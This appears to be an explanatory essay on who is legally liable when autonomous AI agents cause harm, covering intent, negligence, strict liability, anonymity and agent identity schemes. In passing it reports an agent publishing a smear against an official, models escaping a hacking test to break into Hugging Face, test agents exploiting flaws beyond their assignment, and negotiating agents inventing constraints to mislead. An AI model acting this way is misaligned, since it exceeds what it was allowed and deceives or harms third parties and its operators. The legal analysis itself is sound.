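Suppose Scott Shambaugh found out who ran MJ Rathbun and sued. The operator has already denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. They could also argue that they are not liable because they never expected anything like it and the software chose to do it.

The factual claims in that defence may all be true, but whether its conclusion follows depends on the kind of case. A prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, someone suing for carelessness does not, and some rules require no proof of fault.

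### "I did not order it"

This claim matters most in criminal law. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, ranks four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Courts cannot observe these directly, so they infer intent from people's actions and the circumstances, as Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* (2026).

A principal who orders a crime does not escape fault by using software. If someone tells an AI agent to break into a rival's server, a court can treat the agent as a tool, like a burglar's crowbar. Fault is harder to assign when the principal asked for something else. A prosecutor can't easily use the law of accomplices, because an AI agent cannot commit a crime for anyone to assist. Even when the culprit is human, Just Security notes, an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, not merely know about it.

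The break-ins by AI companies' models in 2026 raised the question of how these ideas apply under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Under the Act, it is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to knowingly send code and thereby intentionally cause damage. It is also a crime to intentionally gain unauthorized access and recklessly cause damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company might commit this last offence if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some route to the internet.

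Their argument leaves out the requirement that the access be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI meant its models to attack a test environment, but nothing made public suggests that anyone at the company meant them to enter Hugging Face.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same weakness, because neither defendant was trying to contain the software. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris released a program that was supposed to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker's remote update caused unintended damage, but the company had deliberately connected to the car.

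A court has since ruled on who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off Amazon's site, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that only a person can break the law at issue, and that the person accessing Amazon's computers was the user. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions from them, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

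ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) quotes the court as writing, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool." The court declined to decide what would happen if a developer had more control over its agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

The ruling helps a company whose customers direct the agent. It would help OpenAI much less, because OpenAI was both developer and user in the Hugging Face case and cannot shift the blame to a tool. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent. The ruling also gives developers a reason to have agents act from customers' computers, which Ropes & Gray considers the less risky design. A developer could then supply most of the instructions while the customer does the "accessing".

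Most commentators expect no charges. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives two reasons, which are that the statute requires intentional access and that no human decided to break in. It also quotes a more cynical suggestion that prosecutors might be more willing to bring charges if the models had come from a Chinese company.

Officials have named different targets for prosecution. An executive order in June told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against reckless testing.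 Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company.

Raj has the stronger argument under current law. A legislature could change that by making it a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly, whatever the system then does. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises this possibility for Britain, whose computer-misuse law dates from 1990. Gervais and Nay compare such offences to existing crimes of endangerment, which punish people for creating a risk even if nobody gets hurt. They warn that a broadly worded offence could deter useful work.

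### "I did not foresee it"

A reckless person knowingly takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person doesn't notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Neither needs to have foreseen the exact harm, so Gervais and Nay suggest asking what the operator knew about an agent when deciding to deploy it.

Some of the evidence about what OpenAI could have foreseen was already in print. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, points to the May 2026 paper that introduced ExploitGym, the hacking test the models were taking. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and it warned that agents look for weaknesses outside the ones they have been assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's targets, but only 120 counted, because it had reached the other 90 through a different flaw. In late May, an OpenAI team also saw agents reaching the internet.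 Both findings make it harder to call the escape unforeseeable, although using a different flaw inside a test is not the same as leaving it.

Operators can also foresee that agents will lie. Gervais and Nay ran 100 negotiations between AI agents told to get good terms. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints without being told to bluff. One small experiment can't show how often this happens in business, but a company that has read about it has little reason to be surprised when its purchasing agent misleads a supplier.

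Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat an operator's deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The US Supreme Court set two conditions in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011): the defendant must believe there is a high probability that some fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

That is narrower than it sounds. An operator who reads a log full of threats and then turns off logging probably meets both conditions, but one who never opens the log probably doesn't, and in the laboratory games it was hard to tell avoidance from inattention. Gervais and Nay would let courts infer awareness when an operator in a high-risk field declines to run available tests. This seems right if the operator had a reason to expect bad results, but otherwise failing to test is ordinary carelessness.

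Carelessness is often enough to make someone liable in a civil case. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two forms of it that could apply to people who delegate to AI agents. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control it. The planning official in the invented case could argue both, because the developer gave an agent several social media accounts without checking how it treated people who stood in its way, and then let it publish without approval.

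But some civil claims require more than carelessness. Under US law, though not English law, a public official who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The developer never read the posts, and the agent has no state of mind for a court to examine.

### Judging the software by what it does

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) note that the law already uses two methods that don't depend on knowing what a person was thinking. It sometimes ascribes an intention to people, and it sometimes measures their conduct against that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would be liable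 only if reckless or worse, the people who designed or deployed the program would be liable if they had acted unreasonably.

Ayres and Balkin argue that tests of a person's actual state of mind exist mainly to protect liberty. If people were liable for every honest mistake about a politician, many would keep quiet. Software has no liberty to protect and won't censor itself out of fear.

The operator might still be at fault. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI, and their rule for defamation can impose a higher one. A developer who personally wrote a false post about an American official would lose only if the official proved that the developer knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If an agent wrote and published the same post, the official would only have to prove that the developer had been unreasonable.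 That would discourage people from delegating smears, but it would also expose someone who uses an agent for honest political commentary to more legal risk than someone who types it. Ayres and Balkin keep the ordinary rules for a person who reads an AI's text and decides to publish it, so the extra risk falls on people who let the software publish text they haven't read.

### "The software chose it"

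The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ruled out holding operators liable for their agents' choices the way employers are liable for their employees', because software cannot itself be liable. Gervais and Nay think American law could allow it. They argue that a principal who delegates more discretion normally takes on more risk, and that an agent's written instructions could define the scope of its "employment". An agent told to "improve our chances of approval" would have a very wide scope.

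For the analogy to work, courts would still need to find a wrong for which the operator is liable. Ayres and Balkin's presumed intent could supply one, because a court would treat the agent as having intended the foreseeable harm it did to the official's reputation. This is a proposal, and neither article cites a court that has held an operator liable on exactly this basis.

Courts have found it easier to assign fault when a company used the software to speak on its behalf. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about travelling to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot said he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required customers to request the discount before the flight. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a bill on AI defences, recounts the airline's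 argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website" and ordered it to pay $812.02.

In June 2026 a German court likewise held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Bruce Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that Google had argued that users know not to trust such text blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

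Both companies were easy to identify, and the software's statements appeared on their own sites. Moffatt was also a customer who had relied on the information it gave him. The planning official has none of these advantages, and she must first show that the developer was behind the posts.

California has now banned the argument that Air Canada tried. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law, passed as AB 316, applies only to civil cases (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

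The ban is narrow. The committee's analysis acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this defence, and that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their claim. The California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill might exclude relevant evidence about how an AI behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences remain, and the final text of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. So the developer can't defend itself in a Californian court merely by saying that the agent acted alone, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

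### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant did anything wrong. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the classic examples. A person who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for any injuries they cause, however careful they were, because the activity is unusual and remains dangerous even when done well. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category.

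In the debate about the 2026 break-ins, Jack Nelson, a software company's security chief, told Tucker that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. This is a negligence argument because it depends on the cage being left unlocked. Under Weil's rule, the owner would have to pay even if the tiger had escaped from a locked cage.

One advantage of strict liability is that it removes a reason for companies to stay ignorant of risks. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their safety decisions, because a written risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But the same document can prove that the company knew of the danger. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that negligence rules can discourage companies from gathering evidence about their models' risks. If a company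 had to pay for harm whether or not it knew of the risk, it would have good reason to gather that evidence.

The same post proposes treating anyone who deploys an AI as if they had done whatever it did, and using the AI's own intent wherever the law requires intent. Under this rule, OpenAI would be treated as having hacked Hugging Face. The rule is simple, but it may become harder to judge a machine's conduct as though it were a person's. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that agents can erase their own memories or communicate in artificial languages, and that jurors would have to decide whether a human who did the same would have broken the law.

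The European Union has taken a more limited step. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defect causes certain kinds of harm, as *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025 after the member states and Parliament failed to agree on it.

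| Rule | What it changes | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Every part of the claim, usually including carelessness and causation |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | The claimant needn't show that the manufacturer was careless | A defect, a covered kind of harm, and that one caused the other, though courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult |
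| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence and sometimes presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI's output | Fault and harm |

The remaining directive would do little for the planning official. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a ruined reputation. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, while her complaint is about the developer who used the product. An agent that writes persuasively and follows a broad goal might not count as defective. The withdrawn directive would have helped her more, because its presumption could have linked the developer's careless setup to the posts. Without it, she depends on her own country's law on fault.

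### Several companies, one harm

An agent's act often depends on an operator, a model provider and the makers of several tools, and each can blame the others. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes an agent from Company X that hands part of a task to an agent from Company Y, which calls a third from Company Z. No human chose that combination. If the harm came from their interaction, a court may have no record of what each contributed. AB 316 prevents a defendant from blaming the AI, but it doesn't settle which of the three companies should pay.

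Ayres and Balkin would set each company's duty by its role. The firm that trains a model should test it and filter dangerous output, while the firm that hosts it should make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. Gabison and Xian discuss the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. That is probably the provider if the model has a hidden flaw, but it is the operator if an agent has too many permissions and no supervision. They add that providers and users can divide the risk by contract, though this doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing either of them.

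The choice of rule matters most when one party can't pay. Suppose a court awards the official £100,000 and finds the operator 70% at fault, the model provider 20% and a tool maker 10%, but the operator is a shell company with no money. If each pays only its own share, the official gets £30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full £100,000 from the model provider, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Srinivasan lists both options, along with a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

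If each party pays only its own share of the damages, a principal can benefit by making a company with no assets the operator. Joint and several liability lets victims recover the full amount from any liable party, which makes this tactic less damaging to them and gives providers a reason to find out who their customers are. However, a provider with a small share of the blame may then have to pay for harm that someone else caused maliciously.

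Strict rules raise a similar complaint about fairness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses should bear risks they lacked the expertise to foresee. The man whose assistant removed someone from a fitness class had made a harmless request. A large company can spread liability costs over millions of customers, but a single lawsuit might ruin a shop that uses an AI booking agent. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil reports legal scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would also disadvantage smaller AI developers.

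These objections are stronger against making every user strictly liable for everything than against strict liability for a few dangerous uses, or for companies that build the most capable models. Insurance could also spread the cost, though insurers would need enough experience of such accidents to set a price.

Another drawback of strict liability is that the victim, though no longer required to prove fault, still has to identify the principal and collect damages. A principal who can no longer escape liability by giving vague instructions has more reason to hide behind a false name or a company with no assets. Those who stay visible, such as the shop with the booking agent, would then pay more often than the people the rule was meant to catch.

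### Software that nobody owns

In all these cases there is a person or company to sue, even if finding them is hard. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan about cases where there may be no one to sue. Rajagopalan notes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human in such a role.

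The law professor Shawn Bayern described in 2014 how such software might come to control a company. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow a particular program's decisions, and then resigns. If the company survives, it can own property and make contracts, but it has no members and a program makes its decisions. Gervais and Nay accept at least part of this, writing that AI systems can lawfully operate LLCs in several US states without continuous human oversight.

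The weak point is that the company might not survive. Under a model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that careful drafting could get around such rules, while Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that this was an implausible reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought the loophole was real. He warned that criminals could exploit it and that states competing for company registrations might be slow to close it.

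Even if Bayern is right about company law, resigning doesn't erase what the founder did beforehand. A founder who gave untested software a bank account and an open-ended goal may have been negligent on the day they set it up. But if the program causes harm ten years later, after rewriting much of its own code, a court may decide that the founder's carelessness is too remote from the harm.

In the nearest real case, the founders of bZeroX tried to replace their company with something harder to sue. bZeroX ran a platform for trading digital currencies with borrowed money. In 2021 the founders passed control of the platform to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members hold digital tokens and vote on how to run shared software. One founder told supporters that the change would help protect the project from regulators. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission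 (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, sued the group, by then called Ooki DAO.

The DAO had no office or director to receive the papers, so the CFTC delivered them through the website's help box and posted them in the group's online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this and ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, an old legal category for people who act together without forming a company. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In 2023 the judge fined it about $644,000 and ordered it to shut down its website. The two founders had already settled with the CFTC for $250,000.

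Because nobody defended the case, the judgment is a limited test of the theory. It also depended on human token holders who voted, and a company run entirely by software would have none. If a court could find that company's money or server, it could seize the money or order the host to switch off the server, but neither step would make a person answer for the harm. The victim would have to look for the founder, and the public filing might name only the formation agent who set the company up.

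## Protected anonymity and the costs of traceability

Requiring a name from everyone who acts through a company, a website or an AI agent would help victims, but it would also expose people with good reasons to hide, such as an employee who reports a dangerous product. Courts in the United States, the EU and South Korea have struck down identity rules that went too far.

### Anonymous to whom?

A person can be anonymous to some people and known to others. People arguing about anonymity often conflate four cases that are useful to separate.

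| Anonymous to | Example | Who could still learn the name |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A columnist writes under a pen name | The newspaper, and a court that orders it to tell |
| The other party | A company buys a house for someone the seller never meets | The company's bank or lawyer |
| A trusted third party | A website opens accounts without asking who the users are | An investigator who pieces together payments and network addresses |
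| A court | Someone runs an openly available AI model at home and leaves no usable records | Nobody, unless the person slips up or confesses |

A trusted third party is an organisation that holds a name and promises to reveal it only under set conditions. A bank or a model provider can be one.

A columnist's pen name isn't accountability laundering if a court can find out who the columnist is, because anyone the columnist defames can still sue. But campaign donors are also accountable to voters, who can't ask a judge for the donors' names every time they see an advertisement. Hiding those names from the public can therefore be enough to prevent accountability, even if a court could obtain them.

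### Membership lists and unsigned leaflets

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from the state for failing to register as an out-of-state company. He demanded the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The Free Speech Center says the group handed over its business records, including a list of officers and staff, but refused to name ordinary members. A state court fined it $100,000, more than $1 million in today's money.

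In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a contempt judgment against the NAACP for refusing to give the state its membership lists. Members whose names became public had faced violence and economic reprisals, and the Court found that Alabama had no interest strong enough to justify that risk. The ruling protected ordinary members, who had done nothing except join. The organisation itself remained answerable to the law, since the state already knew who ran it and could sue it.

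The U.S. Supreme Court extended protection for anonymity to individual speakers in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". A school official who supported the tax reported her, and the state fined her $100 for the leaflets without her name.

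Ohio defended the fine by arguing that voters should know who was addressing them and that requiring names deters fraud and libel. The Court replied that strangers learn very little from a private citizen's name. Ohio already had laws against false campaign statements, and nobody had accused McIntyre of making one. A liar could also sign a false name. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier by removing accountability, and that this is usually its purpose. That is true of a smear but not of McIntyre's case, and Ohio found her easily.

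The Court treated money differently from leaflets. It had already approved a rule requiring people to report independent election spending above a threshold, reasoning that such reports discourage donors from buying favours. It also thought a spending report reveals less about a person's opinions than a signature on their own words. Justice Ginsburg added that a state might require names in "other, larger circumstances".

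*Citizens United* (2010) was one of those circumstances. The ruling that freed companies to spend on elections also upheld, by eight votes to one, the duty to disclose who paid for an advertisement. The Court reasoned that disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking and helps voters judge what they hear. Groups could still seek an exemption if they showed a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. In practice, well-advised principals can avoid disclosure by giving through non-profits.

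### Confidential lists and targeted demands

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether donors could stay anonymous to a third party, the state. California required charities to file a form naming donors who gave more than $5,000, and promised to keep the names confidential. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, and nearly all had to file the form.

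The Court struck down the rule by six votes to three. It held that a disclosure rule must be "narrowly tailored", meaning it must fit its purpose reasonably closely but need not be the least intrusive option. California wanted to catch charity fraud, but the trial court had not found one case in which collecting the forms in advance had helped. The state could instead subpoena a charity it suspected or send it an audit letter.

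California hadn't kept its promise of confidentiality either. During the lawsuit, one of the charities found nearly 2,000 confidential forms on the attorney general's website. An expert witness could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in the web address.

Justice Sotomayor objected that the charities had not shown that a confidential filing would hurt anyone. The majority, she wrote, gave donors who want public credit for their gifts the same protection as NAACP members in the segregated South. She has a point about the breadth of the ruling, which covered every charity in California. But a database that leaks and that investigators hardly use would fail even a much less demanding test. A database that regularly helped to catch wrongdoers would be harder to judge.

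New Jersey made a more targeted demand, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). First Choice is a religious non-profit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The state's attorney general suspected it of misleading donors about its mission and subpoenaed the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of most of its donors. His office had received no complaints from the public about the group.

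On 29 April 2026 the Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court straight away. It reasoned that donors may stay away as soon as they hear that an official has asked for their names, and rejected the state's argument that nobody is injured until a judge enforces such a demand. A promise to keep the names secret didn't change this. Justice Gorsuch asked whether it would have been enough in 1958 for Alabama to promise to keep the NAACP's lists to itself.

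The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) reports that the decision makes groups like First Choice harder to investigate, and that even the American Civil Liberties Union sided with First Choice. The ruling also makes it harder for states to follow the Court's advice in *Bonta* to send subpoenas instead of collecting every name, because recipients can now sue as soon as a subpoena arrives. An investigator with solid grounds can still win, but may have to defend those grounds in court before seeing any documents.

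The Court may narrow disclosure requirements further. The Alaska Policy Forum has since asked it to decide whether a state can require groups to name their donors when they discuss an issue relevant to an election but not the election itself, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Alaska Policy Forum v. Alaska Public Offices Commission*.

### Europe closes its ownership registers

In Europe, the main dispute has been over public access to the identities of company owners. A 2018 EU directive required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owner. One businessman in Luxembourg objected that listing him publicly would put him and his family at risk of kidnapping, because his work took him to dangerous countries.

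On 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim v. Luxembourg Business Registers*, the EU Court of Justice struck down the requirement that registers of companies' beneficial owners be open to the public. It held that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Anyone could use the registers to build a picture of a person's wealth, and the owner could not take the information back once others had copied it. Authorities and banks, which are mainly responsible for fighting money laundering, kept their access.

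The Court accepted that journalists and campaign groups that work on financial crime have a legitimate interest in the registers. It rejected the European Commission's argument that the registers should be open to everyone because "legitimate interest" was too hard to define.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands took their registers offline almost at once, and other countries followed. Journalists lost access too, until each country set up a way to apply for it. A 2024 directive specifies who qualifies for access, including journalists, researchers and people about to do business with a company, and gives member states until July 2026 to provide it.

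The planning official from the invented case would probably not qualify, because her complaint concerns defamation and the directive covers money laundering. She could search the register herself in the UK, but in most of the EU she would need a court order or a reporter's help. The businessman's fear was reasonable, but much of the burden of addressing it falls on people in her position.

### South Korea tries real names

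From July 2007, South Korea required websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify the identity of anyone who posted. Most sites did this with the resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 visitors. People could still post under a nickname, so they stayed anonymous to the public but not to the site or to any official who could get its records.

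The law was meant to reduce abuse, but it seems to have made little difference. The communications regulator counted about 14% of comments as abusive in 2007 and about 13% in 2008. Comparing two years can't separate the law's effect from other changes, but a large effect would probably have shown up. Many posters may have assumed that nobody would prosecute them over an insult, so they weren't deterred by the site knowing their names.

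Some services avoided the rule. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube so that it would not have to check identities. Koreans got round the block by choosing another country in their settings.

In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the Korean services Nate and Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers, which Koreans generally could not change at the time. The law gave large sites a legal reason to keep asking for registration numbers, though it wasn't the only cause of the damage, because websites had collected them for their own purposes before 2007.

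The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that the law had reduced illegal posts. The law had driven users to foreign sites, kept out foreigners without a registration number, and discouraged lawful speakers who feared exposure. The judges also pointed to narrower remedies. Police could trace offenders afterward through network addresses, and victims could seek removal or damages.

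The threshold was also badly chosen because it was based on the size of the website. It covered someone who posted a single comment on a popular site but missed someone who ran a hundred false accounts on small ones.

### Three people with AI agents

Suppose an engineer learns that her employer has faked brake tests. She gives the documents to an AI agent and tells it to send them to regulators and reporters, and to answer their questions without naming her. She needs to stay anonymous to her employer, which means staying anonymous to the public too. If every agent had to display its operator's name, she would probably keep quiet.

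An employee may be able to accept a model provider knowing who she is, provided her employer can't easily get the name. The company could sue an unnamed defendant, force the provider to identify her, then drop the case and fire her. American state courts have dealt with this tactic. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman wanted the name of someone who had posted insulting comments about him on a blog. The Delaware Supreme Court required him to try to notify the commenter and to produce evidence for the parts of his claim that he could prove at that stage. He lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the insults as statements of fact.

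This test would rightly treat the engineer's case differently from the planning official's. The official can give evidence that she never took a bribe, so a court would probably order the provider to name the developer. If the company did fake its brake tests, it would struggle to show that the engineer's account was false.

Suppose a manufacturer has its agents open 5,000 accounts, each with an invented name and job, and object to a new pollution limit. Officials who read the objections are judging how many people object as well as what they argue, and the manufacturer has lied to them about the number. McIntyre also implied a group by writing as "concerned parents" when she was acting almost alone, but readers of her leaflet had only to decide whether they agreed with it. The manufacturer could publish the same arguments once, unsigned, without giving up anything it has a right to.

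The officials could correct the count if they knew that one source had sent all the comments, even if they didn't know who it was. There is still a good case for naming the manufacturer, because it is lobbying, and the Supreme Court has long allowed limited disclosure rules for lobbyists.

The third person lives under a government that jails its critics, and he uses an agent to collect and publish videos of police beatings. A rule that only a court may unmask him doesn't protect him if judges there sign whatever order the police bring them. An Alabama court imposed the fine on the NAACP, whose members were safe only because a higher court outside the state's control stepped in. He has no such court, so he is safe only if nobody has recorded his name, or if a company that his government can't reach holds the record and is willing to refuse to hand it over.

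A worldwide duty on model providers to verify every customer would therefore put him in danger. He could avoid verification by running an openly available model on his own computer, but the operator of BOSSAI did the same to break into universities and emergency services. An identity checker would see both men only as customers who won't give a name. Because their agents do different things, a rule based on an agent's powers has some chance of treating them differently.

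### What a fair identity rule would need

These cases suggest six conditions for any rule that makes people identify themselves.

1. It should reveal a name only to those entitled to an answer. Voters may need to know who paid for a large advertising campaign, whereas a defamation victim needs a defendant and the rest of the world does not.
2. It should start at a threshold that reflects what the principal is doing, such as the money spent, the number of accounts, or an agent's power to move funds or enter other people's systems. Below the threshold, nobody should have to collect names.
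3. Unmasking should require an order from an independent court, after notice to the person where possible and some evidence of a specific wrong. A foreign government's order shouldn't be enough by itself.
4. Whoever holds the names should hold as few as possible and delete them on a schedule. Both California and South Korea's websites lost control of what they had collected. Technical designs can also hide a name until a court asks for it.
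5. People who face a real risk of reprisals should be able to get an exemption without first giving their names to the people they fear. First Choice's donors gave their evidence anonymously.
6. The government should have to show that the rule works, and that a narrower one wouldn't do. California and South Korea both failed here.

Some of these conditions conflict. People can stay under a threshold by splitting their activity, so the manufacturer could spread its 5,000 accounts over fifty contractors with a hundred accounts each. To prevent this, someone has to add up the accounts that serve the same principal, which requires knowing who the principal is. A model provider or payment company could do this without publishing the name, but it would then hold the sort of list that hackers and hostile governments want.

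A threshold also leaves some victims without help. A single post by the developer's agent would have harmed the planning official nearly as much as a whole campaign, but it would have fallen below any threshold based on scale. She would have had to rely on whatever records the website and the model provider had kept for their own reasons.

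## Identity requirements: tying an agent to a person before it acts

An identity requirement would make an agent show who it acts for before it could post, pay or make a phone call. Number plates already work this way for cars, allowing the police to look up the owner in a registry without revealing the owner's identity to passers-by.

### What an agent's ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID with two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string of characters. The attributes are any facts that would help someone decide whether to deal with the agent, such as safety test results, past incidents, or the IDs of other agents that created it. Each ID would belong to an "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system. A product name would be of little use to a victim, because millions of people may use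 the same product. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to find its maintenance history.

The company that runs the agent for its user would normally issue the ID and sign it digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A website would check the signature before dealing with the agent.

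Someone could alter an ID on its way to the website, forge one in a company's name, or attach another person's genuine ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and signatures prevent forgery. To stop the use of stolen IDs, the system also has to bind each of the agent's messages to its ID. If this binding fails, a thief's agent could commit fraud under an innocent person's ID, leaving that person in a similar position to the owner of a hijacked router. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

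The most useful attribute for tracing is the link between an agent and the agents it creates. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent sets up several others, possibly at different companies, to make scam calls. The telephone service records an ID with each call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police might have identified the user through network addresses anyway, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so the IDs would mainly save time in this case.

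*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how to attach a legal identity to such an ID. Someone has to confirm who the person or company is and then link them to the agent, but a trusted third party could keep the name private.

Auditors could also add certificates, for example about which tools an agent can use. Somebody would have to revoke a certificate that was no longer true, and the paper leaves open when that should happen. It also warns that certifiers may do their job badly. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often checked nothing, and one study found that TRUSTe-certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

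### A signed permission, step by step

A website also needs to know what the person behind an agent has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digitally signed credential that lets others check who an agent acts for and what it may do. The design extends the technology behind "Log in with Google" buttons.

Suppose a café owner wants her agent to buy a second-hand espresso machine.

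1. She logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token with information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider and gets a token that describes the agent. The company that supplies the agent could do this for her automatically.
3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets limits. The agent may buy one machine from any of three dealers and arrange delivery, for up to £3,000 in total, before 6 p.m. on Friday.
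4. The agent presents the tokens to a dealer's website.
5. The website checks that the tokens are genuine, that the permission hasn't expired, that she hasn't revoked it, and that the purchase is within her limits. Only then does it accept the order.

Many agents currently act through their owner's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because the website can't tell the agent from the owner. If a café owner's agent placed an order using a token that named them both, she couldn't plausibly deny having sent the agent, and nobody could claim she had placed the order by hand.

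The limits work best for things that ordinary software can list or count, such as money, accounts and folders. South and colleagues don't trust an AI model to enforce limits written in everyday language. A phrase like "sensitive data" is ambiguous, and an attacker may trick the model into ignoring the limit. They suggest having a model turn the person's wishes into precise rules for the person to review. But people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

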